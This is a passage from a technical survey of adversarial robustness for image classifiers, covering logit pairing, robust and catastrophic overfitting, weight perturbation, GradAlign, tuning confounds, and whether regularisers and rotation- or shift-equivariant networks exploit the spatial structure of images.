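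Engstrom and colleagues point to two ways logit pairing differs from the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues. It keeps a classification loss on clean images, and its training attack targets a particular wrong class instead of maximising the loss. The choice of attack is the more likely reason for logit pairing's weakness, because TRADES also keeps a clean loss but remains robust under AutoAttack. In TRADES, the training attack tries to maximise the penalty itself. Logit pairing applies its penalty to images perturbed to produce a particular wrong class, so the class scores may differ much more elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

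The squared distance can also shrink without any label changing, since halving every class score cuts it to a quarter. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) therefore analyses logit pairing as partly a penalty on the size of the scores. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) examines two related methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples: logit squeezing, which penalises large scores, and clean logit pairing, which compares the scores of unmodified images. Both only made the attacker's search harder. Adversarial logit pairing did give some protection, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

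### Robust overfitting

Training for longer rarely harms test accuracy in ordinary training, but it can reduce robust accuracy in adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that robust accuracy on test images peaks shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. The paper calls this robust overfitting. The table gives its results for ℓ∞ attacks with PGD, converted from error rates.

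| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The effect is milder at small budgets such as 2/255, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

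The simplest remedy is to stop early, keeping the network that does best on a small held-out set of images. This affects the comparison between TRADES and plain PGD training, because Zhang and colleagues had stopped training TRADES soon after lowering the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%. When they stopped plain PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. Rice and colleagues chose that stopping point using the test images, which inflates the result, but in a separate experiment, choosing it with 1,000 held-out images worked almost as well.

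Standard regularisers were less effective than early stopping. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, early stopping gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Training to the end gave 44.8% with the best ℓ2 penalty on the weights and 50.9% with mixup, which trains on blends of two images.

#### Adversarial weight perturbation

A more specific penalty came from studying how the loss depends on the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs against ten steps of PGD at 8/255. By the end, the network had 84% robust accuracy on the training images but only 43% on the test images. As this gap grew, the loss became sharper, so a small change to the weights raised it by more. Networks trained with TRADES, MART or early stopping had a smaller gap and a flatter loss.

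Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains for flatness directly. If ρ(w) is the adversarial loss with weights w, one can add the amount by which a perturbation v of the weights would raise it:

ρ(w) + [ρ(w + v) − ρ(w)] = ρ(w + v)

The method minimises this for the worst v whose size in each layer is at most a fraction γ of that layer's weights. With γ = 0.01, for example, the weights of a layer can move by 1% of their length. The limit has to be relative, because in a ReLU network one can multiply one layer by ten and divide the next by ten without changing the output. Each training step works as follows:

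1. PGD perturbs the images to raise the loss.
2. One gradient step on the weights finds a v that raises the average loss over the whole batch.
3. The optimiser computes its update at w + v, then applies it to the original weights w.

A flat loss alone does not make a network robust. In the same experiments, the early-stopped network had the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but not the highest test robustness, because it had learned to resist attacks on only 60% of its training images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that AWP's benefit comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. A small weight perturbation slightly improved the best robust accuracy reached during training, but a large one reduced it. Much of AWP's advantage therefore depends on whether the baseline was stopped early.

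Changing the attack may also help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class wins, instead of the cross-entropy, and reports that robust overfitting disappears.

### Catastrophic overfitting and GradAlign

Training with one-step attacks takes several times less compute than training with PGD, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around the twentieth epoch, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. The training loss did not reveal the failure because the network still resisted FGSM. In robust overfitting, by contrast, the network really does resist attacks on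 its training images.

Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Over one such interval, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. The cosine between the directions of the one-step training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the real adversarial examples and the network was effectively training on clean images. Under a weak three-step version of PGD, robust accuracy rose to 86%, a clear case of gradient masking.

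GradAlign, which Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed in 2020, penalises this loss of direction. It adds

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

to the training loss, where η is a random perturbation within the budget. If the gradient points the same way throughout the neighbourhood, one large step is about as good as many small ones. CURE penalises any change in the gradient, whereas GradAlign ignores its length. Minimising the term requires double backpropagation, which uses up much of the time that one-step training saves.

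Simpler constraints on the weights do not solve the problem. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) found that networks with an ℓ2 penalty still lost their robustness late in training, and that clipping the weights helped only partly. Pan's measurements suggest why the training loss cannot correct the failure. The loss changed by at most 7.5% along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters.

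Pan's own method uses two penalties. One is the squared distance between the class scores on clean and attacked images, as in logit pairing. The other, taken from an earlier method called NuAT, is the nuclear norm, or sum of singular values, of the matrix of these differences over a batch. With the penalties alone, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, so Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best.

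*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods with the same architecture, data and training schedule. The table combines some of its results with those for Pan's method, which follows the same protocol. All accuracies are under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
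| FGSM with larger random starts (N-FGSM) | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| LIET, the best earlier fast method overall | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| Pan's penalties with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% | 63 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

FGSM scores well above zero because the benchmark keeps the network that did best on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse. GradAlign scores almost 11 points higher on CIFAR-10. But N-FGSM, which only adds more noise before the attack step, does about as well in a third of the time. On TinyImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD training and gave lower accuracy.

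ELLE, which penalises departures from linearity, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. That spread is consistent with two runs near 47% and one that collapsed.

Pan's method beats LIET by about half a point on each dataset and matches or slightly beats PGD training in roughly half the time. Although logit pairing failed on ImageNet, this result shows that a distance between class scores can contribute to real robustness when the training attack keeps working. But the comparison somewhat favours Pan's method, because Pan tuned the penalty weights separately for each dataset. Pan's method also failed on CIFAR-100, at 11.2%, when it used the CIFAR-10 weight on the nuclear norm, so NuAT's poor result there may come partly from its settings. Four CIFAR-10 runs without a collapse are also weak evidence of reliability, because by Pan's calculation they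 are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

### How much of the gain was tuning?

Papers on adversarial training often compare a new penalty with a baseline that used different settings. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD training and TRADES, changing one setting at a time, and found that weight decay mattered most (*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*). The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

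| Weight decay | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES gains about two points of robust accuracy over PGD training and loses about two points of clean accuracy. The robust gain is far smaller than the nearly ten points that Zhang and colleagues reported over the network of Mądry and colleagues. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds 3 to 3.5 points, more than the TRADES penalty does. The published TRADES code used the lower value and Rice and colleagues used the higher one, and with those settings PGD training beats TRADES by 1.3 points. This is consistent with the finding of Rice and colleagues that an ℓ2 penalty could not replace early stopping. They tried values a factor of ten apart,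 too widely spaced to show differences on this scale, and Pang and colleagues stopped every run early.

Averaging the weights during training can matter even more. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%. The fast methods all use averaging, so comparing them with PGD training without it makes many penalties look more effective than they are. The unaveraged baseline is also weak. Pang and colleagues reached 48.5% with a ResNet-18 and plain PGD training, so averaging may account for only part of the six-point gain.

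Recent penalties that pass a matched test bring gains about as large as those from TRADES, or smaller. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) derives a new adversarial loss from conditions under which minimising a smooth loss also minimises the error rate. On three wide CIFAR-10 networks, this loss beat TRADES with the same architecture by at least 0.6 points under AutoAttack and also improved clean accuracy. The gain in robust accuracy was 1.12 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.29 points on SVHN.

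*S2O* (2026) penalises second-order statistics of the weights to improve robustness under several norms at once. Adding this penalty to an existing training framework gave the highest share of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly under all of AutoAttack's ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

The largest recent gain depended on training without data augmentation, the random crops and flips that most training includes. *TASER* (2026) adds a smoothness penalty that uses a separate model of how images are distributed. In tests on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without augmentation, across PGD training, TRADES, MART and their combinations with AWP, the penalty raised robust accuracy by 6.32 points, averaged over AutoAttack and SPSA at 8/255, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.49. For TRADES, the gain under AutoAttack fell from 7.4 points without augmentation to 1.3 with horizontal flips.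 With the full set of augmentations, the penalty lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2.

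## Which of these methods use the spatial structure of images?

In *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote that multitask learning and regularisation can improve robustness, but that earlier work "did not consider the spatial equivariance in their task". They cited the Parseval networks of Cisse and colleagues, cross-task consistency, and Mao and colleagues' own 2020 multitask paper. To make use of equivariance, they repaired attacked images at test time. They avoided training for it because of a 2021 study by Kamath and colleagues, which they read as finding that such training lowers adversarial robustness.

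Checking the remark against each method requires a clear test of what counts as using spatial structure. Shuffling the pixels provides one.

### The pixel-shuffling argument

Suppose that someone rearranges the 3,072 numbers of every CIFAR-10 image by one fixed permutation P before training begins. The images now look like noise to a person, but they contain the same information, since P⁻¹ restores them. Take any network f and put an unshuffling step in front of it:

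f̃(z) = f(P⁻¹z)

Then f̃(Px) = f(x), so the rewired network gives each shuffled image the scores that f gave the original. The loss is therefore unchanged. The input gradient has the same entries in a new order:

∇_z L(f̃(z), y) = P · ∇ₓL(f(x), y), at z = Px

A gradient penalty does not use information about which pixels are neighbours, because the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of a gradient do not depend on the order of its entries. For example, (3, −1, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 2, −1) both have an ℓ1 norm of 6 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3.74. If the pixels of every photograph are shuffled in the same way, and f̃ is the classifier that undoes the shuffle and then applies f, the objective L + λ‖∇ₓL‖² has the same value for f̃ on the shuffled photographs as for f on the originals.

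The same reasoning applies to most of the other regularisers. Shuffling turns the Hessian H into PHPᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so curvature is unchanged. A shuffled perturbation Pδ is the same size as δ, and PGD takes the same steps with the pixels shuffled, so the objectives of adversarial training, TRADES and MART are unchanged. Shuffling also preserves distances between images, and therefore Lipschitz constants and certified radii. The Parseval penalty depends only on the weight matrices after the unshuffling step, which are unchanged.

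A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position, so it combines neighbouring pixels, and shifting the image shifts its features, apart from effects at the borders and from sampling. If the pixels of every photograph are shuffled in the same way, a network rewired to undo the shuffle must first gather pixels from all over the image. An ordinary convolutional network has no such step and would learn much less from the shuffled photographs. A fully connected network with random initial weights would on average do equally well on the original and shuffled photographs, with or without a gradient penalty.

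With one exception, these methods therefore use spatial structure only through the architecture and the random crops and flips in most training recipes, not through the penalty. The one-pixel shifts in *LipNeXt* and the rescaling of convolutions in Parseval networks only adapt a general constraint to a spatial architecture. The exception is the regulariser of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, which aligns a network's gradients with the edges in the image. It depends on pixel positions, because shuffling the pixels destroys the edges, but it does not compare an image with a moved copy.

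Shuffling pixels does not preserve spatial attacks. For example, a one-pixel shift of a photograph corresponds to a scrambled rearrangement of the shuffled photograph. A penalty that has the same value on shuffled images treats the shift like any other rearrangement of pixels, so there is no reason to expect it to protect especially well against shifts.

Protection against pixel changes may even conflict with protection against shifts. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that the two are nearly mutually exclusive in an artificial task with one highly informative feature among many others. A small rotation or shift can move that feature to any of N positions, where N is 49 for shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. A classifier that relies on the feature can resist ℓ∞ noise, but a spatial attacker can hide the feature among the others. Ignoring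 all N positions defeats the spatial attacker but gives up the feature that made the classifier robust to noise. Photographs have many informative features, so the conflict may be less severe for them.

### Labels that move with the image

Shifting or mirroring an image moves its segmentation and depth labels in the same way. For some tasks, the label values also change. Mirroring an image of a room, for instance, reverses the sign of the horizontal component of each surface normal.

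Training on such labels can teach equivariance by example. Suppose the training set contains an image x and its flipped copy t(x), each with the correct map. A network f that labels both perfectly satisfies f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), where t′ flips the map. But real networks make mistakes, and the loss can be the same whether or not those mistakes move with the image. If a network mislabels 5% of the pixels in each image, the two maps may agree completely once one is flipped back, or they may disagree on up to 10% of the pixels.

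The shuffling argument also applies to the segmentation loss, which is a sum over pixels and does not depend on which of them are adjacent. The labels carry spatial information, but the objective has no term for equivariance. Such labels are not enough to make a network robust. The tasks in the Taskonomy experiments had per-pixel labels, but Ghamizi and colleagues found that adding more tasks did not consistently improve robustness.

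Rotation prediction uses the pixel grid. Shuffling an image's pixels and then rotating it by 90° gives a different result from rotating it first, so the task loses its meaning on a dataset of shuffled images. The correct output is equivariant because each further 90° turn moves it to the next of the four classes. The task also prevents the final features from becoming invariant to rotation, since the rotation head could only guess if they were identical in all four orientations.

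However, this gives only one constraint per image. A network might predict the orientation of a landscape from the position of the sky, even if its features for everything else changed arbitrarily as the picture was rotated. In their equivariance paper, Mao and colleagues contrast such image-level tasks with comparing features at each location, which gives 10,000 constraints for a 100 by 100 feature map.

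Contrastive learning also depends on the pixel grid, because it crops and flips the images, but it encourages invariance instead of equivariance.

### Consistency between tasks

*Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2020) introduced cross-task consistency, which adds to ordinary multitask training the requirement that different predictions about the same scene agree. For example, if an object detector finds a ball where the depth map shows a flat surface, at least one of them is wrong.

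Suppose that f₁ predicts surface normals from an image x, f₂ predicts depth, and a third network g converts normals into depth. With correct answers y₁ and y₂, the basic loss is

|f₁(x) − y₁| + |g(f₁(x)) − f₂(x)| + |f₂(x) − y₂|

The middle term penalises disagreement between the direct route to depth and the route through normals. Training f₁ and f₂ together takes a lot of memory, so Zamir and colleagues use the triangle inequality twice to replace the loss with an upper bound that separates. First, the disagreement between the routes is at most the sum of their errors:

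|g(f₁(x)) − f₂(x)| ≤ |g(f₁(x)) − y₂| + |f₂(x) − y₂|

No term on the right contains both f₁ and f₂, so each network can train separately. Second, the error of the route through normals is at most

|g(f₁(x)) − g(y₁)| + |g(y₁) − y₂|

where the last term does not depend on f₁. The remaining loss for f₁ is

|f₁(x) − y₁| + |g(f₁(x)) − g(y₁)|

This version needs no depth labels while f₁ trains, and it tolerates errors in g. If the true depth is 5.0 but g calculates 5.4 from the correct normals, a comparison with the true depth would penalise f₁ by 0.4 even when it predicts the normals perfectly. The final loss gives no penalty in this case, because it applies g to both the predicted and the correct normals. The full method adds such terms for many tasks and for longer chains of conversions.

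Depth and surface normals are related through differences between neighbouring pixels, so g has to learn some geometry. The consistency loss can therefore pass on spatial knowledge that a separate loss for each task would not. But it only compares predictions for the same image, so a network could predict one self-consistent room from a photograph and a different one from its mirror image without any consistency penalty. The loss also stays the same if the pixels of every image and label map are shuffled in the same way and f₁, f₂ and g are rewired to match.

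The accuracy gains were uneven. Zamir and colleagues trained on Taskonomy and tested on both Taskonomy and Replica, a set of detailed indoor reconstructions. On Replica, consistency training lowered the average error from 4.96 to 4.80 for normals and from 1.99 to 1.63 for depth (multiplied by 100). On Taskonomy, both errors rose slightly. The gains were larger when Zamir and colleagues converted the predictions into another task's output before measuring the error. On Replica, for example, the error in depth calculated from the predicted normals fell from 4.69 to 2.07. That measure closely resembles the training objective, so it favours the method.

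Consistency training also lowered the error on unfamiliar images before any adaptation, by 12.8% on blurred photographs, 15.8% on scenes from the video game Doom and 5.5% on outdoor driving scenes. None of these tests involved an attacker. Zamir and colleagues left adversarial robustness and classification for later work, so their paper does not support the claim, for which it has been cited, that the method improves adversarial robustness.

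#### A test under attack

*Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (Yeo, Kar and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method that was tested against an attack. The method converts an image into several simpler versions, such as an edge map, a greyscale copy and a blurred copy. A separate network makes a prediction from each version and estimates the uncertainty at every pixel. The final prediction is an average that gives more weight to predictions with lower estimated uncertainty. Cross-task consistency was an optional addition to training.

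The table gives errors (multiplied by 100) under an iterative version of FGSM with ten steps at 8/255.

| Method | Surface normals | Reshading | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 13.03 | 27.26 | 8.36 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 13.36 | 27.75 | 8.27 |
| Cross-domain ensemble | 10.40 | 18.93 | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training | 5.45 | 8.07 | 2.39 |

The cross-domain ensemble reduced the single network's errors by 20% to 31%, but adversarial training reduced them by 58% to 71%. The experiment does not isolate the effect of consistency, since the ensemble also differs in its inputs and its weighting. The attack evidently did not find the worst perturbations for the adversarially trained network. That network's reshading error fell from 9.39 at a budget of 2/255 to 8.07 at 8/255, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. The attack may have missed some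 of the worst perturbations for the ensemble too.

### Penalising changes under rotation and shift

A more direct approach is to penalise the network when rotating or shifting the image changes its prediction. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that small rotations and shifts fool classifiers trained in the ordinary way, and that adding randomly transformed images to the training data gives relatively little protection.

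Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, minimise

L(f(x), y) + λ · max over t in S of D(f(x), f(t(x)))

S contains rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, and D measures the difference between two predictions. If D is the KL divergence, the objective is that of TRADES, with spatial transformations instead of small pixel changes. In another version, the classification loss also uses the transformed image.

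During training, the program either tries ten random transformations of each image and keeps the most harmful, or runs five gradient steps on the angle and the two shifts. Gradient steps are adequate for training, but they often miss the most harmful transformation, so Yang and colleagues test with a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 versions of each image. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies all of them correctly. A finer grid of 7,500 versions lowered accuracy only slightly, so the smaller grid approximates the worst case well. A comparable search isn't feasible for pixel perturbations, which have thousands of dimensions instead of three.

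The table shows averages over five training runs of a ResNet-32.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid attack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and small shifts | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| The same, with KL penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% | 96.23% | 90.92% |
| Worst of ten transformations | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
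| The same, with KL penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to random transformations raised accuracy under attack by 15 percentage points. This worked slightly better than training on the worst of ten transformations without a penalty, and took much less computation. Combining the penalty with worst-of-ten training gave the best result in the table. The penalised network still reached 77.34% when the classification loss used only the original images, so the penalty is enough to teach spatial robustness. Penalised networks also matched or beat several networks with rotation symmetry built into their architecture. Yang and colleagues chose λ by accuracy under attack on the test images, which slightly inflates the penalised networks' results, but a wide range of values worked well.

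#### Why clean accuracy need not fall

Yang and colleagues also proved that spatial robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any invariant function. It also assumes that each image belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions, all with the same label. If a classifier gives different answers within a set, an attacker can pick the worst of them. Giving one well-chosen answer for the whole set is at least as good against the attacker and does not reduce clean accuracy.

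Pixel perturbations do not divide images into separate sets. If image A is within ε of B, and B is within ε of C, a classifier that gives the same label to any two images within ε of each other must give A and C the same label, even if they are more than ε apart. A chain of such steps can connect images of different classes.

The assumptions hold only roughly for real photographs. Rotating a stored image blurs it slightly and cuts off its corners. Rotating every image by 30° in each direction also produces overlapping sets. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to training on the worst of ten transformations lowered clean accuracy by 1.35 points. On SVHN it raised clean accuracy slightly, probably because photographed house numbers are often tilted.

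These results cover only rotations and shifts. The penalty does not limit the network's response to other pixel changes, so the results are not evidence about robust accuracy at 8/255. The penalty applies to the class scores, which should stay the same when the image is rotated or shifted, so it trains the network for invariance but leaves its inner features free to change.

### Matching features location by location

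A recent loss does constrain the inner features. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*, add it to self-supervised training of a vision transformer, which computes a feature vector for each patch of an image. Their method, SER, works as follows:

1. The program makes two copies of an image, x₁ = g₁(x) and x₂ = g₂(x), using quarter turns, flips and changes of scale.
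2. The first few layers, f⁽¹⁾, produce a grid of feature vectors for each copy.
3. The program applies the relative transformation g = g₂g₁⁻¹ to the first grid, so that its locations line up with those of the second.
4. A contrastive loss makes the vectors at matching locations similar and pushes them away from vectors that belong to other images.

The loss compares g(f⁽¹⁾(x₁)) with f⁽¹⁾(x₂) at every location. For a quarter turn or a flip, g moves the vectors to new places on the grid. SER leaves out cropping in this part of the training because no transformation can restore the missing parts of an image. The usual self-supervised loss still makes the final features invariant. Lee and colleagues call predicting a transformation, as in the rotation task, an implicit way to encourage equivariance.

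The results depend on where the loss acts. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on the learned ImageNet features and a score for how well the final features follow rotations (higher is better).

| Layer with the equivariance loss | ImageNet accuracy | Rotation equivariance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.44% | 0.804 |
| 3 | 69.28% | 0.840 |
| 9 | 68.72% | 0.888 |
| 12 (last) | 68.18% | 0.924 |

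Applying the loss to later layers made the final features more equivariant but less useful for classification. This makes sense because a class label should not depend on orientation. Even at layer 3, the loss accounts for only part of the gain, since accuracy was 68.82% with the same changes to the training images but no equivariance loss.

SER also raised average accuracy by 1.11 points on ImageNet-C, which contains blur, noise and similar corruptions, and by 1.22 points on ImageNet-P, which includes small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. These distortions are not designed to fool the network, so the gains are not evidence that SER protects against an attacker.

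Other recent papers also test symmetric networks under attack, but the symmetry comes from the architecture instead of an added loss. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) builds rotation and scale symmetry into convolutional layers. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) starts with a shift-invariant network and relaxes the symmetry during training by adding information about each patch's position. On ImageNet, adversarial shifts did substantially more damage to networks that kept this information at test time than to strictly invariant versions.

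### How the methods compare

The table shows the results of the shuffling test for each method's objective, ignoring the architecture and any extra crops and flips. The last column shows what the objective requires when the image moves.

| Method | Does shuffling change the objective? | Requirement when the image moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, curvature and linearity penalties | No | None |
| Parseval and Lipschitz constraints | No | None |
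| TRADES, MART and logit pairing | No | None |
| Aligning gradients with edges | Yes | None |
| Segmentation and depth tasks | No | None |
| Cross-task consistency | No | None |
| Rotation prediction | Yes | The predicted angle changes to match |
| Contrastive learning | Yes | The final features stay the same |
| Invariance-inducing regularisation | Yes | The class scores stay the same |
| SER | Yes | The features at each location move with the image |

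The remark in *Robust Perception through Equivariance* is therefore correct about the three works it cites, since none of their objectives has an equivariance term, but it would not hold for all earlier training methods. Three years before, Yang and colleagues had penalised a classifier for changing its prediction when the image moved, and rotation prediction had made image orientation part of the training task.

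## Does building rotation or shift symmetry into a network protect it?

Building rotation or shift symmetry into a network's layers guarantees that the network responds predictably when an image moves, whatever weights it learns, whereas a training penalty such as SER only encourages this. Such networks resist the movements that their layers cover, but researchers disagree about whether they also resist pixel perturbations. Some found that symmetry makes a network easier to attack, and others found that it can almost replace adversarial training.

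### Convolution with quarter turns

Shifting an image shifts the output of an ordinary convolutional layer, but rotating the image does not simply rotate the output. For example, a filter that responds to vertical edges gives a strong output for a picket fence and almost none when the image is rotated by 90 degrees.

Group-equivariant convolution, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, solves this by applying each filter in several orientations. (A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the four quarter turns.) Let R turn an image by 90°, and let w be a filter. The first layer computes four feature maps from it:

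yₖ = (Rᵏw) ∗ x, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

where ∗ stands for convolution. Turning both the filter and the image simply turns the output, so (Rw) ∗ (Rx) = R(w ∗ x). When the layer receives the rotated image Rx, map number k is therefore

(Rᵏw) ∗ (Rx) = R((Rᵏ⁻¹w) ∗ x) = Ryₖ₋₁

When the input image rotates by 90°, each map also rotates by 90° and moves to the next of the four places, with the last returning to the first, so the layer is equivariant. Later layers receive four maps for each earlier filter, so their filters have four slices, which rotate and change places in the same cycle. If the network ends by averaging its features over all positions and all four orientations, rotating the image by 90° cannot change the label. Without that averaging, the label may change even though the features are equivariant.

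The guarantee covers quarter turns because they map the pixel grid exactly onto itself, which a rotation by 30° does not. Similarly, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) note in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a convolutional network with global pooling is invariant only to shifts by multiples of its total downsampling factor, and only if pixels that leave one edge of the image return at the opposite edge. With three layers that each halve the resolution, the guarantee covers shifts by multiples of 8 pixels, but not a shift of one pixel.

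### Attacks that move the image

The standard spatial attack, from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), searches a grid of rotation angles and shifts because gradient steps get stuck at the loss's many separate peaks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh ran this attack on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, and rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to three pixels reduced its accuracy from 95.7% to 5.9%. The network was convolutional, so approximate shift equivariance was not enough to protect it against the combined attack.

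In 2018, Beranger Dumont, Simona Maggio and Pablo Montalvo found that rotation-equivariant networks were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Regularisation can also provide this protection. The invariance-inducing regularisation of Yang and colleagues matched or beat several architectures with built-in symmetry.

In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, Hagay Michaeli, Haggai Maron and Daniel Soudry tested the effect of exact shift symmetry. They used AF-XCiT, a vision transformer designed to be invariant even to shifts by a fraction of a pixel, provided that the image wraps around at its edges. Transformers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each patch of the image lies, which breaks the symmetry. Michaeli and colleagues trained one version without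 the encoding, one that kept it throughout, and one in which it faded to zero over the first 320 of 400 epochs, so that the finished network was shift-invariant again. The table gives ImageNet accuracy.

| Network | Unshifted images | Random wrap-around shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XCiT | 70.5% | 68.8% |
| AF-XCiT, no encoding | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| AF-XCiT, encoding kept | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| AF-XCiT, encoding faded out | 71.1% | 71.1% |

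Random shifts lowered the accuracy of the version with the encoding by only about one point. When an attacker chose the worst wrap-around shift, that version lost far more accuracy than the two invariant ones. The gap was much smaller under two more realistic attacks, shifting the crop and interpolating between pixels. These attacks change what appears at the edges or blur the image slightly, which the symmetry does not cover. Small camera movements produce this kind of shift and never a wrap-around one, so exact symmetry offers less protection in practice than it does against wrap-around shifts.

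### How shared labels can shrink the margin

Protection against movement does not imply protection against pixel perturbations. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, point out that an exactly invariant classifier is equally easy to fool on original and rotated images. Suppose the perturbation δ changes the label of x. Then

f(Rx + Rδ) = f(R(x + δ)) = f(x + δ)

so the rotated perturbation Rδ changes the label of the rotated image, and it has the same size. Symmetry spreads whatever robustness the network has evenly over the rotated copies, but this argument does not determine how much there is.

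Singla and colleagues give a simple example in which symmetry greatly reduces robustness. The images have d pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1. One class is a single image of a white dot on grey, and the other is a single image of a black dot in the same place. The images differ only at the dot, by 2, so a linear classifier can place its boundary at a distance of 1 from each. An attacker then has to turn the dot completely grey to reach the boundary.

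Now require every shifted copy of an image to have the same label. A linear classifier computes the score w · x, where w has length 1. A white dot at position s gets the score wₛ and a black dot there gets −wₛ. The lowest score of any white dot is the smallest entry of w, and the highest score of any black dot is minus that entry. The gap between the classes is therefore

2 · (smallest entry of w)

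The squares of the d entries add up to 1, so the smallest entry is at most 1/√d and the gap is at most 2/√d. Both reach these limits when all the entries are equal, in which case the classifier responds only to average brightness. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 1,024 and the widest possible gap is 2/32, or 0.0625. An attacker can then change the classifier's answer by darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/1,024, about an eighth of one step in an 8-bit image. Singla and colleagues prove that every shift-invariant linear classifier can use only average brightness to tell images apart.

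Shift invariance alone does not force such a large loss. A nonlinear rule that adds the brightest pixel value to the darkest gives 1 for a white dot anywhere and −1 for a black dot anywhere. The smallest perturbation that brings the white dot's score down to 0 lowers the dot to 0.5 and darkens one other pixel to −0.5. Its ℓ2 length is about 0.71, however large the image is. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both classes, because a white dot and a black dot in different places are only √2 apart. In this example, symmetry alone reduces the best possible distance to the boundary from 1 to 0.71, and also requiring a linear boundary reduces it to 0.03.

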